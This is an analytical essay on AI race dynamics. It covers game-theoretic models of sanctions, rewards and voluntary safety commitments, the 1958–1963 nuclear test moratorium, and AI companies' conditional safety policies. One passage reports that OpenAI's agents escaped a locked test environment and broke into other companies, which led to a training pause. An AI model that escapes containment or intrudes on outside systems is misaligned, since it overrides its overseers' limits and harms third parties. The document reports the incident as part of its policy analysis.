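*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* adds two strategies to the short race, in which conditional safety had made no difference. A *punisher* always takes precautions. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher slows the rival by d steps per round and itself by k, for instance by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. A *rewarder* also always takes precautions, but it speeds up a safe rival by d steps and slows itself by k, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff.

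Both incentives affect speed, which determines who wins a short race. But the punisher can respond only from the second round on, so an unsafe rival still takes an early lead.

Suppose a sanction costs both sides the same, so that k equals d. If d is less than the speed advantage s, the offender still wins the prize B, but it needs r = (W − d)/(s − d) rounds to complete the W steps. Leaving aside the income earned along the way, the punisher is risk-dominant when

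B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + B/r), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With s = 1.5 and a race of 100 steps, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Speed that each side loses | Rounds the offender needs | Punisher spreads above a setback risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 72% |
| 1 | 198 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 395 | 50% |
| 1.5 or more | Never finishes | 33% |

Han and colleagues write that the condition is easier to meet when r is smaller, but both the formula and their advice to slow the offender as much as possible imply the opposite.

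At a loss of 1, the punisher stops itself completely. It gives up very little, because it was going to lose the prize anyway. In most social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the offender much more than the punisher.

In every row except the last, the offender still collects the whole prize, but later. The delay lowers the offender's payoff because the model calculates payoffs per round. If developers cared about their total winnings from the race, a sanction that only delayed the offender would leave the threshold at about 67%, however long the delay.

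A sanction that slows the punisher only slightly can let it overtake the offender. Suppose the sanction slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the offender by 1, so that they advance 0.7 and 0.5 steps per round. Within three rounds, the punisher makes up the half step it lost, and it wins the prize after about 142 rounds, which is worth 70 per round to it. In a long enough race, a punisher can overtake whenever the sanction reduces the offender's speed by over s − 1 steps per round (0.5 here) more than it reduces the punisher's. Retaliation can never do this because it only makes the two speeds equal.

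In the model, such a sanction is too effective. Punishing is risk-dominant at any setback risk, and when that risk is above about 6%, even a lone punisher does better against unsafe developers than they do against each other. Punishment therefore spreads even in the innovation zone, where the risk is below 33%, an outcome Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

That conclusion again leaves out harm to outsiders and depends on counting payoffs per round. When payoffs are counted over a whole race, the innovation zone almost disappears, so a sanction would suppress little beneficial risk-taking.

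### When rewards work

Two rewarders speed each other up, so each advances 1 + d − k steps per round. Their threshold against unsafe developers is

p_r > 1 − (1 + d − k)/(3s),

which is lower than the one for always safe only if a reward gives more than it costs. If d is 3 and k is 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%.

Rewarders never become common, because an always-safe developer accepts the reward, gives nothing back and wins the prize. They help indirectly by displacing unsafe developers, after which always-safe developers displace the rewarders. In the dilemma zone, unsafe developers can then return and restart the cycle.

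Sanctions reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards in most of the dilemma zone. Rewards do better when they take a lot from the giver but benefit the recipient far more, as with the figures above at a setback risk of 75%. At low risk, rewards don't suppress risk-taking. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high.

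However, the figures in the reward example are hard to believe. Two careful developers that reward each other advance 2.5 steps per round, while an unsafe developer advances 1.5. If collaboration sped up development this much, precautions would hardly slow anyone down.

In The Conversation, the modellers advised regulators to concentrate on "AI sprints" and warned that regulating "AI marathons" could stifle useful work. A regulator has to know how long a race will last to follow this advice, and also has to know the risk to choose between sanctions and rewards.

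### Binding promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a rule that does not require a regulator to know the risk. Before the race, each developer may promise to take precautions in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only a developer that signs and then breaks its word faces a penalty. There are five strategies:

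| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If either has not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safe, and slows a rival that breaks its promise | Unsafe |
| Lenient signer | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe non-signer | No | – | Safe |

The payoffs follow from the earlier race. Take 100 steps, a prize of 10,000, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a setback risk of 60%, and let a sanction cost each side one step of speed per round. If signing is free and income is again left aside, each developer can expect this much of the prize per round:

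| Expected payoff per round | Against punishing signer | Against lenient signer | Against cheat | Against open risk-taker | Against safe non-signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Lenient signer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Cheat | 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Open risk-taker | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Safe non-signer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

When a signer meets an open risk-taker, both are unsafe from the first round and they tie, so each expects 30. The signer is no worse off for having been willing to sign, and it earns 50 whenever it meets another honest signer. Honest signers therefore have the advantage over open risk-takers when

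B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This threshold is 33%, which is also the level of risk above which safety benefits developers as a group. Below it, developers who openly take risks do better, and nobody penalises them. Support for the agreement therefore depends on the risk, as long as developers' results reflect that risk and others copy the developers who succeed.

The penalty is needed only against cheats. A cheat expects 20 against a punishing signer, compared with 50 for an honest signer, but expects 60 against a lenient signer. Lenient signers earn as much as punishing signers until a cheat appears, so a population can drift towards leniency, and cheats can then take over. The population can recover because cheats and open risk-takers, who refuse to sign, earn the same against each other. Once enough cheats have drifted into open risk-taking, honest signers can displace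 them.

An outside institution can close this gap by penalising cheats, so lenient signers no longer depend on others to do it. If it slows a cheat by one step per round from the second round on, the cheat falls behind and loses the prize. But if it slows the cheat by only half a step, the two developers advance equally and the cheat keeps its early lead. Cheating would then be worthwhile as long as the risk of a setback stayed below about 50%.

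### Commitments compared with sanctions on everyone

In the simulations by Han and colleagues, developers that openly take risks dominate when risk is low, signers that punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that are safe without signing dominate at higher risk. Above a risk of 67%, a signer no longer gains by being unsafe against a safe non-signer, which helps explain how safe non-signers can persist.

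Voluntary commitments outperform sanctions applied to everyone in two situations. The first is when sanctions are effective and burden the punisher little. Applying them to everyone then suppresses unsafe development in much of the low-risk range, where it is beneficial in the model, while a voluntary agreement lets developers who are open about taking risks avoid this suppression. The second is when sanctions harm the punisher as much as the offender. Unsafe development then remains common in a large part of the dilemma zone if sanctions apply to everyone, and voluntary commitments reduce it. At a setback risk of 60%, commitments lead to less unsafe development than universal sanctions for most strengths of sanction.

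Developers are mostly safe under either system at 75% and 90%. The results are similar when an institution punishes, and under weaker or stronger selection. Some cheats survive under costly sanctions, so a voluntary agreement still needs an effective penalty.

### What changes from conditional safety

The same race shows where an agreement improves on conditional safety:

| Situation | Conditionally safe developer | Punishing signer |
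|---|---|---|
| Before the race | Does not know what its rival will do | Knows whether its rival has signed |
| Rival is openly unsafe | Safe in round one, then loses the prize by half a step | Unsafe from round one, and ties |
| Rival promises safety but is unsafe | Copies it from round two, and the rival expects 60 | Stays safe and slows it, and the rival expects 20 |
| Unsafe developers after a broken promise | Two | One |

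The condition is met before the race starts, so an honest signer does not lose the opening round to a rival that openly refuses. As a result, the threshold at which safe behaviour spreads falls from 78% to 33%, even without a penalty. The penalty is meant to stop a developer from signing and then cheating to gain the same half step.

Signers can now punish each other without acting unsafely. But they still respond to a refusal to sign by acting unsafely, so retaliation against a developer that openly takes risks starts earlier under the agreement. If signers stayed safe against those who refuse, they would lose every prize to them and the threshold would return to 78%. Signers also act unsafely against a careful developer that declined to sign, whereas a conditionally safe developer would have matched its precautions throughout.

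A formal promise can also prevent some disputes. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* argues that legal promises are usually more precise than informal ones about what counts as cooperation. Developers that agree in advance on which tests to run are less likely to mistake an honest difference of opinion for a breach.

### Developers that refuse to sign

The most obvious objection is that the developers most likely to be careless will stay out of the agreement. This is plausible because the developers that most underestimate the danger would see no reason to sign. One that puts the setback risk at 20%, for example, expects 60 per round from a race in which both are unsafe, compared with 50 from mutual safety.

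The voluntary-commitment model also covers only agreements between two developers. If one of five developers refused to sign, the agreement could fail to take effect, or all the signers could drop their precautions. Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to later work.

One response is to make joining an agreement worthwhile in itself. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models two players who decide whether to sign a costly agreement before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. An institution has a budget of 2 per player. If it spends this on punishing broken promises, signing and cooperating is risk-dominant as long as the agreement costs the pair less than 2. If it rewards kept promises instead, the limit rises to 6.

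The difference arises because only players who sign can be punished, while rewards give the others a reason to join. Spending part of the budget on everyone willing to sign increases cooperation further, especially when the rest is spent on punishment. But if this part is too large, too little is left to enforce the promises, and players who sign and then cheat take over. The comparison assumes that a given sum buys as much reward as punishment. Rewards may also become expensive when most players comply, as Han acknowledges.

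Experimental evidence supports penalties more strongly than this model does. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, fines increased cooperation considerably even when they were too small to make cooperating in a selfish player's interest, while rewards alone helped only a little.

Allowing people to stay out can strengthen cooperation among those who join. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) shows that some penalties leave both cooperation and defection stable when a group project is compulsory, but lead to cooperation when participation is optional. This is weak support for voluntary agreements in a technology race, because a developer that refuses to sign a safety agreement keeps racing, whereas someone who opts out of a group project takes no part in it.

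### Penalties that come too late

A penalty also has to take effect before the offender wins the race. Under the sanction above, which leaves the punisher advancing 0.7 steps per round and the offender 0.5, the punisher can still win the 100-step race if the sanction starts within 36 unsafe rounds. An unpunished offender finishes in 67 rounds.

A cheat can also keep its promise until fewer than three steps remain, then break it and win even though the sanction begins one round later. Only a penalty that takes back some of the prize would deter this, and it would work only if the enforcer still had power over the winner.

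The delay can become harder to tolerate as an agreement goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up with the frontier. In one example, the time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Once it drops below 6.9 months, in the nineteenth month of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

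Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable until nearly the end of the thirty-second month, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. In Gan's model, the response is to resume development, which a government can order quickly. A court case that took more than a year would come too late even at the start of the pause.

Agreements can also ease the problem by reducing what a party gains from a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning. An agreement that makes a decisive lead hard to gain gives an enforcer more time to act.

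### Who should have the power to punish

Rivals have a reason to abuse sanctions. Suppose a developer can slow another by a full step per round while slowing itself by 0.3 steps, and it falsely accuses a careful rival. The rival stops, while the accuser continues at 0.7 steps per round and wins the whole prize, worth 70 per round. Honest competition would have given it 50, so it gains 20 per round from the false accusation. If the sanction also slowed the accuser by a full step, both would stop and neither would gain. The sanctions that slow the accuser least are therefore the best at deterring cheats, but also the most tempting to misuse.

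Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company might use a cyberattack or other means to slow a competitor for bad reasons. Their model excludes this because in it only safe developers can punish, and they punish only real breaches.

An institution with no stake in the race would not have this motive, but it would need access to the developers' work and enough authority to slow them down. Han and colleagues expect it would probably have to be international, since the developers may be in different countries. In their model, the institution detects every breach, makes no mistakes and costs nothing to run. If it missed half of all breaches, or if developers believed it favoured one of them, signing would be much less attractive than it is in the model.

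They also argue that ordinary legal contracts could enforce safety promises. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* points out that a legal system can make someone carry out a promise or compensate the other party, as well as punish a breach. For example, a court could order a developer to complete skipped tests before releasing a product, which would restore the precautions and take away the developer's lead. A conditionally safe developer cannot force a rival to complete its tests, and can respond only by skipping its own.

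## Conditional restraint by states and AI companies

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, each on condition that the others did too. No court or treaty obliged them to, and the arrangement lasted almost three years. AI companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies, and in 2026 several of their leaders said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did.

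### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union became the first to announce an end to its nuclear tests, but it reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued theirs. It gave up little by making this offer, because it had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. The United States and Britain went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own at the end of September.

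In August, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The United States could renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress on inspection. Britain made a similar offer. All three countries tested heavily in the weeks before the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower declared that these explosions released the United States from its promise, but that it would not test for the time being.

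The Soviet Union then stopped testing. Strict tit-for-tat would have required the United States to test in reply, so the moratorium began only because Eisenhower tolerated a breach.

The promises soon became looser. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse and promised only to give notice before any new test. The United States still did not test during the remaining 20 months of the moratorium.

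Neither side could have hidden a large test in the atmosphere, which spreads radioactive debris across borders. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. In August 1958, experts from both sides concluded that a network of about 170 land posts and a few ships could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. New American measurements soon raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons. American scientists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could muffle the explosion by a factor of up to 300. The three powers never built the network.

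The United States and the Soviet Union also had no agreed definition of a test. In 1960 and 1961, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. The United States did not count them as tests, but the Soviet government might have if it had learned of them.

France strained the bargain in a different way. It had no part in the talks, and it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union had promised not to test as long as the Western powers didn't, and France was an ally of the United States and Britain. If French tests counted, the condition had already failed. If they didn't, the Soviet Union had to hold back while a member of the opposing alliance tested, and neither Washington nor London could make France stop.

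In the models of larger groups, one unsafe developer makes every conditionally safe developer drop its precautions in the next round. The Soviet Union instead waited more than 18 months after the first French nuclear test before announcing, on 30 August 1961, that it would resume testing. It cited the French tests, but it also blamed Western policy, and the announcement came during a crisis over Berlin. The long wait suggests that the French tests were more a justification than a cause.

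### How the moratorium ended

The first Soviet test followed on 1 September. On 3 September President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to give up atmospheric tests, without requiring inspections, if the Soviet Union stopped at once. The Soviet Union refused, and by early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. Overlooking a breach had worked in 1958, when the Soviet Union was finishing a series of tests, but it failed in 1961, when another series was beginning.

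Fear of secret underground tests had dominated the negotiations, but the Soviet breach was public from the start. The Soviet Union had prepared for it in secret, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume. The United States carried out a first underground test within two weeks of the breach but needed almost eight months to begin a large atmospheric series. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, a firm responds as soon as it sees a breach, so only the time until detection matters. The Soviet Union, however, gained its lead mainly from the time the United States needed to prepare.

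Retaliation then did what critics of reciprocity fear. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

The moratorium had also covered only nuclear tests. Both sides kept designing and building weapons, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961.

### What the 1963 treaty changed

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. They had failed to agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

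Under the treaty, a party could still respond to a breach by withdrawing if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it now had to give three months' notice. Kennedy had said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. When the Senate approved the treaty, the government promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, which would deny a rival the head start that the Soviet Union had gained in 1961.

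France and China refused to join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The original three still kept to it because they no longer made their restraint depend on everyone else's. They also gave up less than they had in 1958, since they could still test underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union each did so hundreds more times.

The treaty gives reason to hope that rivals in a technology race can sustain restraint they can observe in each other. It gives much less reason to expect restraint that would slow them down, since the ban lasted partly because it left them another way to continue.

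### Precautions that depend on rivals

Most AI safety policies are sets of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model. These rules depend on the model's abilities, so a company that strictly follows them takes the same precautions whatever its rivals do, like the always safe developer in the race models.

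Anthropic (2023) began close to this position with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It committed to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

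In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote with a broader exception to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The footnote was still in version 2.2 of the policy in May 2025. Anthropic wrote that if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

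OpenAI adopted its own version on 15 April 2025. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announces the change. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

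Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, and named Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, as a critic. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed what the whole of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires, encourages or allows, and concluded that it does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation.

The two companies' clauses still differ, because OpenAI's requires a company to stay above its rival's level of safety. Suppose two companies follow OpenAI's rule and a third, careless one releases a dangerous system. The two may lower their precautions towards the third company's level but must stay above it, and neither can use the other as a reason to go lower. Anthropic's footnote set no such floor, so a company following it could match a careless rival completely, as a conditionally safe developer does.

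Both clauses rest on the idea that one more poorly protected model adds little danger once a rival has released one. That is plausible for misuse, because a terrorist who can already use one such model gains little from a second. It is much less plausible for harm that a model causes on its own. If each poorly protected model had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, a second would raise the total chance from 5% to almost 10%. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out weaker safeguards in that case, as long as OpenAI assesses the risk honestly. In its footnote, Anthropic assumed from the outset that the added risk was small.

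### Anthropic's change of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

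An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that pauses, had not yet arisen. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected a rival to make an unsafe move, whereas a conditionally safe developer changes course after a rival has made one.

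An appendix sets out what still depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
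| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

To count as "highly capable", a model must cross the policy's demanding threshold for automating research, which Anthropic initially described as the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic specified in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. This revision also narrows the two commitments to delay, which apply only above the threshold.

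In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the biggest change is in the safeguards Anthropic starts from. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

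In the race models, this is the difference between conditional safety and the unsafe-first reciprocator, which never takes precautions when its rival follows the same strategy. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which promised to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals did. But two companies with this policy could each wait for the other to adopt the stronger safeguards that future models may need.

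The commitment to delay while in the lead could break that deadlock because it makes the leader hold back first, but it ends when the lead does. In the main example of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that waits for its rival to catch up gains only if both then pace themselves. Anthropic's policy ensures this only if every relevant competitor can show that its models are safe. A single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, much as France's nuclear tests in 1960 could have released the Soviet Union from its testing moratorium.

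### Whether the pause had ever been a promise

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but later became more positive. They see a real collective problem, and think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not carry out. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to pause. The new policy replaces the pause with required regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally.

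They worry about how the change will affect others. A company that paused would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to act. Acknowledging high risk in a report that justifies a release would not have the same effect. Other companies may also treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

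Some critics felt misled. Many people had understood the pause as binding, although the footnote had made it conditional since 2024. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which included a promise to delay development if needed, and argued that it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless others are not delaying". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* goes further and concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent".

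That conclusion overlooks the conditional commitments, but the complaint matters for reciprocity because a conditional policy can influence rivals only if they know the condition. If Anthropic's competitors believed that it would pause whatever they did, its restraint gave them no reason to be careful. Competitors who had read the footnote knew that Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but they didn't know when it would do so.

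Anthropic partly softened its position in April by clarifying in version 3.1 of its policy that it might also consider pausing in other cases. By July, Anthropic said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" such pauses to make its models safer, but a promise to consider pausing gives rivals very little to rely on.

### "If everyone else paused"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a month before the policy changed, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also favoured going more slowly but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with geopolitical rivals who were building the same technology at a similar pace. Amodei added that if the United States stopped selling advanced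 chips to China, Anthropic and DeepMind could settle the question between themselves.

These statements don't show whether the speakers are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a player would rather have everyone pause than have everyone race. To tell the two apart, the interviewer would have had to ask whether Hassabis would still want to race once the others had stopped. The answer he did give also didn't commit DeepMind to anything, since nobody expected every company and country to pause.

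OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own training. Altman later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

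A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's. A day later there were more than 1,200. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

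Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces OpenAI's statement supporting the letter. OpenAI believed frontier model development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argued for preparing early, because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will be too late or will have to use much worse methods. The moratorium supports this argument. In 1958 the three powers stopped testing before they negotiated about inspection, and they still had no inspection system when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

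### From willingness to a plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went beyond a conditional preference on 12 September and argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Amodei cited the speed of recent progress, including early signs that AI was helping to improve itself, and the incident at OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and finally governments would extend the limits to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

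The order suits conditional cooperation because a company can let evaluators in first without losing much speed, and their access gives rivals a better chance of learning whether it keeps its later promises. Within a day, Altman promised the same access. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Elon Musk, who leads a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right" and that Hassabis also agreed. However, Altman and Musk did not endorse the whole plan, and matching an offer of access does not commit a company to matching a slowdown.

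Amodei and Altman also disagreed about the law. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so Amodei asked for waivers that would let companies coordinate their pace. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. Both may be right. A company can admit evaluators or announce its own conditional policy without an agreement, but the joint limit on development that would keep each company from falling behind does raise the legal problem.

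Among these companies, OpenAI has the clearest record of slowing down. It paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while it prepared new safeguards. OpenAI did this in response to its own agents' behaviour and did not make it conditional on rivals doing the same. The restraint was short, however, and outsiders knew of it mainly because OpenAI disclosed it.

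Other conduct points towards continued racing. Anthropic has filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale, and Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to expand. On 9 November, two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that month that the model set a record on an index of AI capabilities and exceeded the earlier trend. Outsiders therefore cannot yet see a slower pace in Anthropic's products. The release doesn't prove that the essay changed nothing, because Anthropic may have done much of the work on the model before September.

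### Rules that do not wait for rivals

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which relied more on law. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

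Such a law would remove the problem of who goes first, because every American company would have to wait under the same rule. The government could stop an offender's training, whereas a rival could only respond by speeding up. Companies use new models in their own research long before customers see them, so outsiders would find it hard to check the waiting period, and the rule would depend on the evaluators. The law would not bind foreign developers, so Chinese companies would be in the same position as France in 1960, except that they are much closer to the front of the race.

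The US government's response has been mixed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Trump said in early November that guardrails were acceptable as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. That makes his tolerance for safety rules conditional on a rival's progress. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

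The commitments the government has obtained so far are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the accord that the companies signed at the White House in September.

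None of these steps requires a company to slow down. They could still help the companies observe each other, if the auditors examine unreleased models and rivals learn what they find. The first deadline will also test whether the companies keep their promises to each other. Hiring an auditor costs little, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. The accord sets no penalty for missing the date. If one company misses it, the other five will have to decide whether to keep their own auditors.
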